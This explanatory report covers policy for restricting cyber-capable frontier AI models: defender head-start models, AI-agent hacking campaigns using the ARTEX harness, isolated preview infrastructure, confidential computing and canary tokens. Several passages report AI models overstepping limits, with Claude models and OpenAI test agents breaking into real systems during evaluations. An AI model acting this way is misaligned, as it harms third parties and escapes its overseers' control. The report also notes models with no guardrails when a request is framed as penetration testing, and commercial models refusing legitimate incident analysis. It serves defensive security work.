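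A patch can also help attackers, who can work out the flaw by comparing the new version of a program with the old one. This used to take days or weeks, but according to Landolt and colleagues it now takes hours. Software makers have traditionally relied on responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits, usually 90 days, before publishing. That works if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime and customers can install the patch before attackers learn from it, but AI models make both conditions less likely to hold.

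In July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to receive reports of flaws found using AI, verify them and pass the most urgent to government and infrastructure operators. Commey points out that the announcement included no results for repair times.

### A game with a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* models the race between repair and attack as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first, choosing a window of W weeks during which only the defender has the new model. After that, the attacker gets it too. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides, which leaves them with the previous generation.

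The defender and the attacker then compete over up to three vulnerabilities, and each takes one action a week. The defender must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker must detect the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for a patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model, except that shipping a tested patch always works. Once the attacker has a working exploit, every attack does damage in proportion to the share of unpatched computers. Users install a shipped patch at a steady rate until all of them have it after about nine weeks, a figure based on Edgescan's 63 days.

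A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Using the probabilities the authors estimated for Mythos Preview, we can add up the steps for a single flaw:

- Defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to ship a patch
- Attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to a working exploit
- Attacker with Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 12 weeks to a working exploit

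If the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker usually finishes first. The defender usually finishes first when the attacker has only the older model, but users still need time to install the patch.

The full game has the same pattern. When both sides used the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's total loss, which went from 13.8 to 13.2. One unit of loss is a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, and the total also includes a small amount for the defender's work. Keeping the attacker one generation behind helped the defender much more, cutting the loss to 9.5 and attack frequency to 0.26.

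The laboratory's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities and 12 weeks with one. When the probabilities were redrawn 150 times for each of four generational steps, some window beat both immediate release and withholding in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step.

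The direction of this result is more credible than the number of weeks. The probabilities are estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five security experts. The cost of delay is an assumption, because no public figure exists, and a higher cost shortens the best window. The conversion from rounds to calendar time is also approximate, as the paper acknowledges.

The game is also harder to apply to state-sponsored adversaries, because it assumes that the attacker gets the new model on the day the laboratory chooses and never earlier. In the game, nobody steals a login and no rival publishes an equal model, so h is zero in the head-start formula and G is at least as long as the window. But 24 weeks is about five and a half months, well within the AI Security Institute's range of four to seven, so a state might catch up before the window closed. Even if it did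 not, a window of that length would give an average head start of 4.2 months at h = 0.1 and 1.9 months at h = 0.5.

Of the abilities tested, patch writing and patch testing had the largest effect on whether attacks succeeded, ahead of every attacking skill. This suggests that a developer could help defenders as much by paying for engineers and test systems as by extending the restriction.

### What state groups do without the restricted models

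In October 2026 several security companies reported that hackers linked to China were using ARTEX. It is a harness, software that gives a language model tools such as a command line, records what it has learned, and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. It works with almost any model, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after the abuse became known, but copies were already circulating.

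CrowdStrike, an American security company, traced one campaign to an espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence companies. The agents ran mainly on models from China's DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

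The number of victims is uncertain. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives about 140. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had either confirmed a break-in or had moderate confidence of one at about 70% of the targets. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed further activity by the intruders inside nine organisations. Nine is therefore the firm minimum, and the figure of 140 includes less certain cases.

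The gain in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while the company saw more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX. A person still chose the targets and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens.

The methods were old. At a Greek government body, the agents used keys supplied by the operator to read mail and then enter the internal network. The network key came from a 2024 email leak, and the login keys came from a 2022 file and had probably never been replaced. CrowdStrike did not name the body, but Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the case to a breach at the Greek foreign ministry, which the country's cybersecurity chief blamed on a known Chinese group.

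Microsoft attributed a separate ARTEX campaign to a Chinese state actor that it calls Storm-0940. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), the group had targeted hundreds of organisations since September and often gained high-level access to their cloud systems in less than three hours. One victim was ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that manage other companies' IT. From there the group tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 downstream customers.

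Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. The group's agents tried to guess passwords at eight organisations more than 151,000 times, and every attempt failed. The successful sign-ins used credentials stolen from ConnectWise, and it is not known how the group got them. The security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address on almost 1,000 customer accounts, with successful sign-ins on more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

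On 13 November the FBI then warned that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attackers' systems because they were capable and fairly cheap and had no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI blamed a variety of malicious actors and named no government, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). On 30 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. It said these tools don't change attackers' techniques "or the vulnerabilities they target" but let them work faster and on a larger scale, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

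These groups did not need Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, but some hackers combine Chinese models with American ones on general sale. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a suspected Chinese state campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands. Vapor Panda may also have had paid subscriptions to other advanced models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

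### What a stronger model would add

Judging by the ARTEX campaigns, restricting the best models is largely pointless against the automation of familiar attacks, because state groups already have what they need. The gap G is zero for that kind of work, so the restriction gives defenders no head start. A patch found with Mythos would not have protected the Greek body either, because its problem was a set of old keys.

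The same campaigns also show the limits of cheaper models, since they relied on stolen credentials and known weaknesses and often failed. In an earlier case, Palo Alto Networks' researchers watched a hacker in Zhuhai, China, connect an agent to a DeepSeek model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists three vulnerabilities that the agent tried to exploit on its own. All three attempts failed because of login settings on the target systems, and the hacker had more success by hand. He was one individual with no known link to a government, and the same settings might have stopped a stronger model. But a model that can discover unknown flaws has another way to break in, and the public reports on ARTEX don't describe its agents discovering any.

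A small lead in reliability on each step can also become a large lead over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as the AI Security Institute's simulated network does, and that each step succeeds independently with the same probability. At 90% per step, the model completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it does so 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it does so 60% of the time. The last two completion rates match the results for the April and May versions of Mythos Preview. This example is simplified, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry a failed one.

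A good harness makes up some of the difference. If one route fails, ARTEX's agents try another, and using a cheap model keeps the price of many attempts low. Microsoft built a defensive system in which more than 100 specialised agents found critical flaws in Windows. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* quotes a Microsoft executive who wrote that the "durable advantage" lay in the system around the model. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Its system also uses frontier models, so it is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

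Price would probably decide how a state used a restricted model. At Mythos Preview's rate of $25 per million input tokens, the 1.4 billion tokens from that single Vapor Panda intrusion would have cost $35,000. The same usage across 200 targets would cost $7 million. An intelligence service using a stolen login would not pay the bill, but the account's owner would notice the charges. A state would do better to use DeepSeek on the easy targets and save the restricted model for finding new flaws or for the few networks that had kept the cheaper agents out.

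Because ARTEX accepts almost any model, such a group could also start using a better one quickly. When a state obtains a Mythos-class model, by theft or otherwise, it will already have the tools, operators and list of targets, so the head start could end abruptly.

### Who has to wait

Restrictions can delay defenders as well as states. In July, staff at the AI company Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. According to Commey, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers.

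Commey's paper asks whom withholding a model delays most. It compares four policies:

1. Controlled access, in which the developer keeps the model on its servers and chooses the users.
2. A defender-first window, followed by publication of the weights.
3. Immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove.
4. Immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random time. A group that finds one at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative starting values for λ are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The restriction therefore leaves adversaries with more time using a comparable model, on average, than defenders have, as it does whenever the adversaries'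 rate is higher.

Releasing the model helps only those who don't yet have a substitute. If the model is worth q to a group, release adds on average q·e^(−λt) to what that group has at time t. With the starting values, the gain after one year is 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50q for defenders. Amateur attackers who have no way to get a substitute gain nearly the full q, which is a good reason to keep a restriction even if spies can get around it.

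Commey ranks the policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from both kinds of attacker and the downside of publishing weights that nobody can recall. With the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, and controlled access is third. When Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations, safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

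These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not odds that a policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what would have to be true for each policy to win. Controlled access does best when amateur misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes slowly. Open weights do better when many independent defenders can turn a model into working protection. A small hospital may be far less able to do that than a state. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3, which a government can afford more easily than a hospital.

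The paper also gives the chance that defenders finish in time. If they deploy their protection at a rate μ, the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 4. A one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless one would do barely better. The formula also applies to the earlier head-start example, with h for λ and G for τ. If repairs take 63 days on average and G is six months, the probability that a given repair is finished before the adversary catches up is about 80% at h = 0.1 and 49% at h = 0.5. These figures assume that the repair starts on the first day, and the odds are much worse for a flaw that waits months in a queue.

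### Whose software gets repaired

Both models assume that defenders' repairs protect the systems attackers want to get into. A week after Glasswing's launch, Park and Shih (2026) questioned in *Margin of Safety #51* whether that was true of its partners. They work for Forgepoint, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies. They wrote that the named partners mostly make operating systems, cloud services and network equipment, while foreign states want to get into power grids, telephone networks, transport and hospitals. Those sectors often run older code and have fewer people to maintain it. Park and Shih counted almost 40 suppliers of industrial control systems alone, about as many as Glasswing's additional, unnamed members at launch.

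Anthropic partly answered the objection when it admitted infrastructure companies to the programme in June. The first partners' repairs also protect other organisations, because ministries and hospitals run software from Microsoft, Apple and Google. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, spies can no longer use it against a foreign ministry that installs the update.

But the newcomers started two months later, in sectors that Park and Shih describe as notorious for decade-old software and slow patching. A power company often can't stop its equipment to install an update. If the gap is four to seven months, much of it may pass before such a company finishes testing its first patches.

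The October intruders also targeted organisations that Glasswing had not put first, including ministries, think tanks and a supplier of IT services to smaller companies. They got into several of them with old or stolen credentials. Such organisations need someone to replace old keys and watch for strange logins at least as much as they need a list of new flaws. Commey would tie any early access for defenders to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not make repairs themselves. A developer that followed this advice would widen access according to how much of that work was finished, rather than on a set date.

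## Separate infrastructure for previews

Defenders can reach milestones such as tested patches only if the adversary stays out long enough. In the head-start formula, this depends on h, the monthly rate at which an adversary breaks into the restricted model. One way to lower h is to run an unreleased model on its own systems, so that accounts and connections meant for other models do not give access to it. In April, a contractor's permission to use other Anthropic models reportedly also gave access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that the same controls covered both.

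IANS responded by advising companies to treat previews of frontier models as "crown-jewel infrastructure", and to manage keys, web addresses and contractor departures as strictly as they do for their most important live systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a related policy called differential security. A developer would list its internal models, identify those that pose more risk than its best public model, and protect them well enough to withstand ordinary state operations. It could test strict controls on a few systems before applying them everywhere.

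A specialist quoted by Security Magazine summed up the case for separation: "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". A rule fails if somebody writes it badly or forgets to apply it, whereas an account can't reach a system it isn't connected to. But people also have to configure separate networks correctly. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests because someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar.

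### The parts of a separate system

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for separate preview infrastructure, but security specialists and the developers have described most of the parts. The basic step is to give the preview its own accounts and network, so that keys for the public models don't work on it and an intruder in the public service has no network connection to it. The developer pays for a second set of login, logging and update systems, and for AI chips that may sit idle when partners aren't using them. Some links remain, such as administrators and suppliers who serve both systems.

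Servers in the preview network should refuse any user, device or program that is not on an approved list. The same rule can cover outgoing traffic, so that malicious code inside the network cannot send the weights to an unapproved address. Somebody has to approve each new user and connection, which delays legitimate work. People also have to be removed from the list when they leave the project.

A developer can also give each preview a random address, so that nobody can work it out from earlier models' names. If a naming format leaves open 20 likely names and 30 likely dates, an outsider needs at most 600 guesses. A random 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an outsider making a billion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. This costs almost nothing, but partners have to store the address in their software, and a single leaked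 settings file would reveal it. The servers therefore still need to check the account making each request.

Credentials can be bound to a registered device. A security chip in the user's computer holds a secret key that never leaves it, and at each login the server sends a random number for the chip to sign. A password copied to another machine then fails. 1Password's *Beyond patching* lists tying access to verified hardware among Anthropic's recommendations to defenders. The partners have to register every laptop, replace lost ones and find a way to register cloud servers that may exist for only a few minutes. Their staff may also work in many countries. When OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to partners based in the United States, those partners' overseas employees had access too, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Device binding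 doesn't stop malicious software on the registered computer and, like a passkey, can't stop a user from willingly sharing access.

Previews should also stay out of the general environments where contractors work on many models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats. That lapse involved filters rather than logins, but it is another sign that Anthropic's controls were weaker for contractors. Each preview would instead run on a separate system, with named accounts only for the contractors assigned to it. This would slow testing, because vendors could no longer move staff to a new model overnight. An assigned contractor could also still misuse the access.

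Finally, each partner could copy its code into a sealed workspace, where the model would examine it and only reports and patches would come out. Anthropic already asks outside evaluators for something similar when they test models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks that their test environment normally have only one outside connection, to the model itself, with the keys stored elsewhere, and that someone verify this before every evaluation. A sealed workspace prevents a user from using the model to attack somebody else's live network. But a bank would have to copy sensitive code into the workspace and rebuild enough of its systems there for the model to test them, and reports on unpatched flaws would still leave the workspace.

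### Encrypting weights in use

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing closes much of this gap. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* uses an industry consortium's definition of it as the protection of data in use by computing in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment is an area of the hardware that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read.

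A server gets access to the weights in four steps:

1. It starts the approved software inside the protected environment.
2. The hardware measures that software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The model's owner compares the measurement with the expected value, a step called attestation.
4. If they match, the owner releases the decryption key, and the hardware decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

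An administrator who tampers with the software changes its measurement, and so never receives the key. Corvex, a cloud company, sells a service built this way to developers who want to run models on other people's computers (Corvex, 2026).

The slowdown can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off. The protected server handled 1% to 3% less work with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% less with standard software. Most of the avoidable loss arises when the main processor sends instructions to the AI chips, because encryption increases the time each instruction takes from about 3.5 to 15.7 millionths of a second. With the protection on, a test program that sent 181 instructions per step took 2.41 times as long per step when it sent them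 one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them. In training, the protected server handled 10% to 13% less work.

At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, a 3% loss would add about $4 if Anthropic passed the full cost on to customers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to benefit from a low figure, but they also reported the poor results. They did not test whether the protection can be broken.

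Published descriptions differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chips' memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chips control who may read that memory but hold the weights there as plain text, because decrypting them on every pass would be too slow. Corvex's announcement also describes the weights as "cleartext" inside protected memory during use, so the *CloakLM* account is probably more exact. If so, anyone who defeated the access control could read the weights.

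Physical attacks are a further weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards protected environments that run with very little overhead but give up resistance to hardware tampering. Criminals rarely get into a data centre with the right equipment, but a state could recruit a technician who works there. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users must still trust the chip's manufacturer and outside network operators.

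It is also uncertain how well the method works for the largest models. In April *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judged it practical for smaller models but said that frontier systems would need better protection on the AI chips themselves. Asad and Grunseid's tests on such chips included a model with 397 billion parameters (individual weights), which is encouraging, but they used a single server and did not measure traffic between servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, notes that a working system must also protect prompts on their way in and answers on their way to the customer.

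The same hardware can hide customers' requests from the developer. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reported that OpenAI began a pilot of this, called Private Inference, on 25 November. However, this would also prevent OpenAI's staff from reading the requests of a spy using a customer's login. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a compromise in which software reviews the content and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer shares more. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the remaining difficulties. A developer running a restricted preview could encrypt the weights and still read the requests.

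### Replaying the April access and a state's approach

The table applies each part of the design to the April access and to two ways a state might get in through a partner.

| Part | Contractor's access in April | Recruited engineer at a partner | Hacked computer at a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and network | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Access denied unless listed | Stops it, unless the contractor was listed for Mythos | No effect | No effect |
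| Random location | Very probably stops the guess | No effect | No effect |
| Device-bound credentials | Stops others from using a copied login | No effect | Stops use from elsewhere, but not from that computer |
| No general contractor route | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Sealed workspace | Stops anyone without an account there | Limits targets and what leaves | Limits targets and what leaves |
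| Confidential computing | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Any one of several inexpensive parts of the design would have stopped the group in April, even if another had been badly configured. Confidential computing, the most elaborate part, would have made no difference, because the group reportedly wanted answers and never had the weights. Device binding is harder to judge. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* describes the contractor's credentials as compromised. If outsiders had copied the credentials, requiring a registered device would have kept those outsiders out. If the contractor joined in willingly, as other accounts suggest, the group could have used the contractor's computer. The design would also have to cover every unreleased model. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could use many others, and a strict system for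 Mythos alone would have left those open.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits the electricity company's engineer. She logs in from her registered laptop to an account on the separate system, copies in a component that her company uses, and asks the model to look for flaws. The service is interested in the component because foreign ministries also run it. The model finds a flaw, the workspace releases the report, and she photographs her screen, all with every part of the system working as designed.

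A hacked laptop gives much the same result without her knowledge. Malicious software waits until she has logged in, then sends its own requests through her session. The secret key never leaves the security chip, but the intruder doesn't need to copy it. The sealed workspace helps a little in both cases, because the service can't direct the model at a foreign network from inside the workspace, and the developer could limit each partner to its own code. That limit would help more at a small company than at Microsoft, whose own code runs on a large share of the world's computers.

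We can put numbers on the difference. Let a be the monthly rate at which an adversary gets in by side routes, such as vendors and public accounts, and let b be the rate at which it gets in through authorised partners. If the routes are independent, the adversary stays out for t months with probability

e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a + b)t)

so h is a + b. Suppose that h is 0.5 and that the adversary's own models are six months behind, which gives an average head start of 1.9 months. If side routes account for 0.4 of the total, closing all of them raises the average to 4.5 months. If they account for only 0.1, it rises to 2.3 months. These rates are illustrative, but hobbyists probably depend on side routes much more than an intelligence service does. A service that found the side routes closed could also put more effort into the partners, which would raise b.

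### What developers and cloud providers have built

OpenAI announced the strictest requirements after it concluded in August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

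Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges. It had also designed its networks so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted a large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

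OpenAI made many of these changes to contain its models after its test agents broke into Hugging Face. Network barriers can also slow a human intruder. But the two August announcements mostly concern research and testing, while customers use Astra through ChatGPT, the Codex programming tool and the company's API. OpenAI has not described a separate system for approved Daybreak members, so it is unclear how much the changes help secure their access.

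Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, around the launch of Mythos Preview, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default and that internal services must verify each other's identity. Fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that contain weights. These changes implement parts of the design above, but none of the listed changes addresses the vendor route that the April group reportedly used. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. At the end of August it was still developing security practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

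Full isolation is further off. In May, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, partly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include equally strong physical security. Anthropic added data-centre security to a set of goals due by July 2027.

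Some models already run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to unsecured ones. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that lets US government agencies run and train NVIDIA's open models on their own isolated computers. The system protects the agencies' data and the versions they train, but anyone can download the original models. *The OpenAI trajectory*, an undated blog post, lists OpenAI among eight companies cleared to deploy on classified networks. That claim is unconfirmed, and clearance doesn't mean that a restricted cyber model is running there.

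In December, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS installs and operates the system, and that its hardware prevents both companies from seeing what customers do. Wheatley does not list Mythos among the models, but Claude Fable is available in some regions. If the offer includes Fable 5.2, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.2, a copy of those weights could be stored in a customer's building, where resistance to physical attack matters most, and Anthropic would be unable to see the requests.

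### What isolation costs defenders

Arrangements like AWS's exist because partners want the model close to their own data and tools. A software company may want Mythos to read its bug reports, run its usual tests and work alongside other AI agents, as frontier models do in Microsoft's system of more than 100 agents. A sealed workspace cuts those connections. The developer can let partners bring their tools in with the code, or offer a finished service such as Claude Security to those that need only findings and patches. That should satisfy many smaller members. A large company would have to rebuild much of its engineering systems inside the workspace, and some would probably use a weaker model instead.

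Isolation can also slow repairs. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch, on average, about a week and a half before an attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a working exploit. If moving code in and findings out added two weeks to every repair, the defender would lose that lead. The workspace would also be harder to maintain, since Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing performance problems partly switch off in protected mode. But much of the delay and extra work comes at the start. Once a partner has connected its code and automated the transfer, later repairs should go faster. OpenAI's large training run resumed within weeks, although that is research, and a hospital has fewer engineers to adapt its systems.

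Staff may also resist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals which ignore the cost of implementation will increase inertia, and recommends asking employees how stricter security would affect their work. The potential for resistance is another reason to use separate infrastructure for only a few dangerous previews at first.

Critics can also object that a central preview system would be an unusually valuable target, because it would hold the weights, many partners' code and reports of unpatched flaws. Partners need those reports to write patches, so they would keep their own copies as well. Suppose each of 50 partners has a 1% annual chance of having its reports stolen, and the central system has a 1% annual chance of having everyone's stolen. Adding the central system raises the chance of at least one theft a year only from 39% to 40%, but it doubles the average number of partners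 exposed, from 0.5 to 1. A state would also try harder to break into the central system, so 1% may be too low.

The developer can reduce that damage by giving each partner's workspace its own encryption keys and deleting code and reports as soon as the partner collects the results. The weights must be well guarded anyway, and a small system with few connections is easier to defend than one that also serves the public. If the partners' code is too sensitive to gather in one place, the developer can still put the model on a separate network and leave the code where it is.

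## Canary tokens and monitoring of use

A separate network does little to stop an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because she is authorised to use it. Defenders who rely on detection assume that someone like her, or an intruder using her laptop, will eventually get in, and they try to limit how long that person has access.

In the head-start formula, h was the monthly rate of break-ins, and one break-in ended the head start for good. Suppose instead that the developer discovers and closes each break-in after D months on average, and the adversary then has to start again. Each cycle has 1/h months outside and D months inside, so in the long run the adversary has the model for this share of the time:

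D / (1/h + D)

At h = 0.5, the adversary spends two months outside between break-ins. If each stay lasts six months, it has access to the model 75% of the time. That share falls to 19% if each stay lasts two weeks, about as long as the April group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published, and to 3% if each lasts two days. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of shorter stays, because an intelligence service keeps the flaws it found during each one.

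### How a canary token works

A canary token is a planted item with no legitimate use, such as a fake password or a decoy file. Almost any attempt to use or open it is therefore worth investigating, whatever the person does next. Canary tokens would have been useful in April, when the filters had nothing to block because the group's requests were reportedly harmless.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company, which makes monitoring software, detected an intruder in April 2025. Grafana had planted false keys to Amazon's cloud service among the real secrets stored with its code. The intruder exploited a flawed automated workflow, copied some of the secrets and ran a tool that checks which stolen keys work. The tool tried a planted key, which set off an alert, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana had put separate keys in individual code repositories,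 so staff could also tell from the alert where the intruder had got in.

Planting a token is easy. Most of the work comes afterwards, in recording where each token is, watching for alerts at all hours and knowing how to respond to them. The tokens also have to be convincing. The intruder's tool could recognise some free tokens without trying them, and the alarm sounded because Grafana had paid for better ones. Grafana warns that advanced attackers have their own methods and that tokens are not enough to keep them out.

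### Decoys around a restricted model

A developer could create decoy model names that follow its usual format but lead to no model, and raise an alarm whenever an account requests one. If the April group did get in by changing a model name, a wrong guess might have hit a decoy. Decoys work best if the real preview has a random address, because a guess based on the usual format can then reach only a decoy or nothing.

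Hobbyists and bots hunting for unreleased models would constantly set off such decoys on a public service. Grafana limits its tokens in public code repositories for a similar reason. Far fewer people work inside a contractor's systems, so a single hit there would justify a phone call.

False credentials are also useful in contractors' systems. The criminals who tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys would probably have taken a planted key along with the real ones, and the developer would have learned of the theft as soon as they tried to use it.

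A document can contain a link that alerts the document's owner when somebody opens the file, unless the reader is offline. A partner could also write a vulnerability report about a decoy server. Anyone who then tried to exploit that flaw would very probably have read the report. This would be useful against an intelligence service that has broken into a partner's network to read such reports and has no need to access the model.

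Giving each partner a different marker also lets the developer trace a leak to a partner. With 200 partners, for example, the developer would put a different decoy address in each one's instructions, and a request to one of those addresses would show whose copy had leaked. The request would not show whether an employee had passed the copy on or an intruder had stolen it. An adversary inside two partners could also compare their copies and find the markers.

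### The honeyword calculation

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, worked out how well decoys protect stolen passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who copies the file can often recover them by testing guesses. Juels and Rivest proposed storing each user's real password in a list with decoys, which they called honeywords. A separate, well-guarded server stores only the position of the real password in each list and raises an alarm if somebody logs in with a decoy.

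A thief who recovers all k passwords and picks one at random is right with probability 1/k. The thief therefore sets off the alarm with probability

1 − 1/k = (k − 1)/k

For k = 20, which Juels and Rivest recommended, that is 95%.

The same calculation applies to somebody guessing model names. Suppose the usual format allows 600 names, of which one belongs to the preview, 19 are decoys and 580 lead nowhere. If the guesser tries names in random order, the first of the 20 live names they reach is equally likely to be any of them, so they hit a decoy before the preview 95% of the time.

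This assumes that the decoys look as plausible as the real item. If an attacker's best method picks the real one with probability ε, the chance of an alarm is only 1 − ε, however many decoys there are. Juels and Rivest give the example of the password "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physicist might choose but a decoy generator would be unlikely to produce. Anthropic announced the name Mythos on the day the April group got in, so decoys with other names would have fooled few people. Good decoys would have needed the right name with different dates or endings, and even those would have failed if the leaked format made the right location obvious.

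An intruder who learns the real item from an insider picks it with certainty. Then ε is 1 and the chance of an alarm is zero. Let s be the share of an adversary's attempts that have this help. The overall chance of an alarm is

(1 − s) × (k − 1)/k

| Items in total (k) | No inside help (s = 0) | Help in half of attempts (s = 0.5) | Help every time (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
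| 20 | 95% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |

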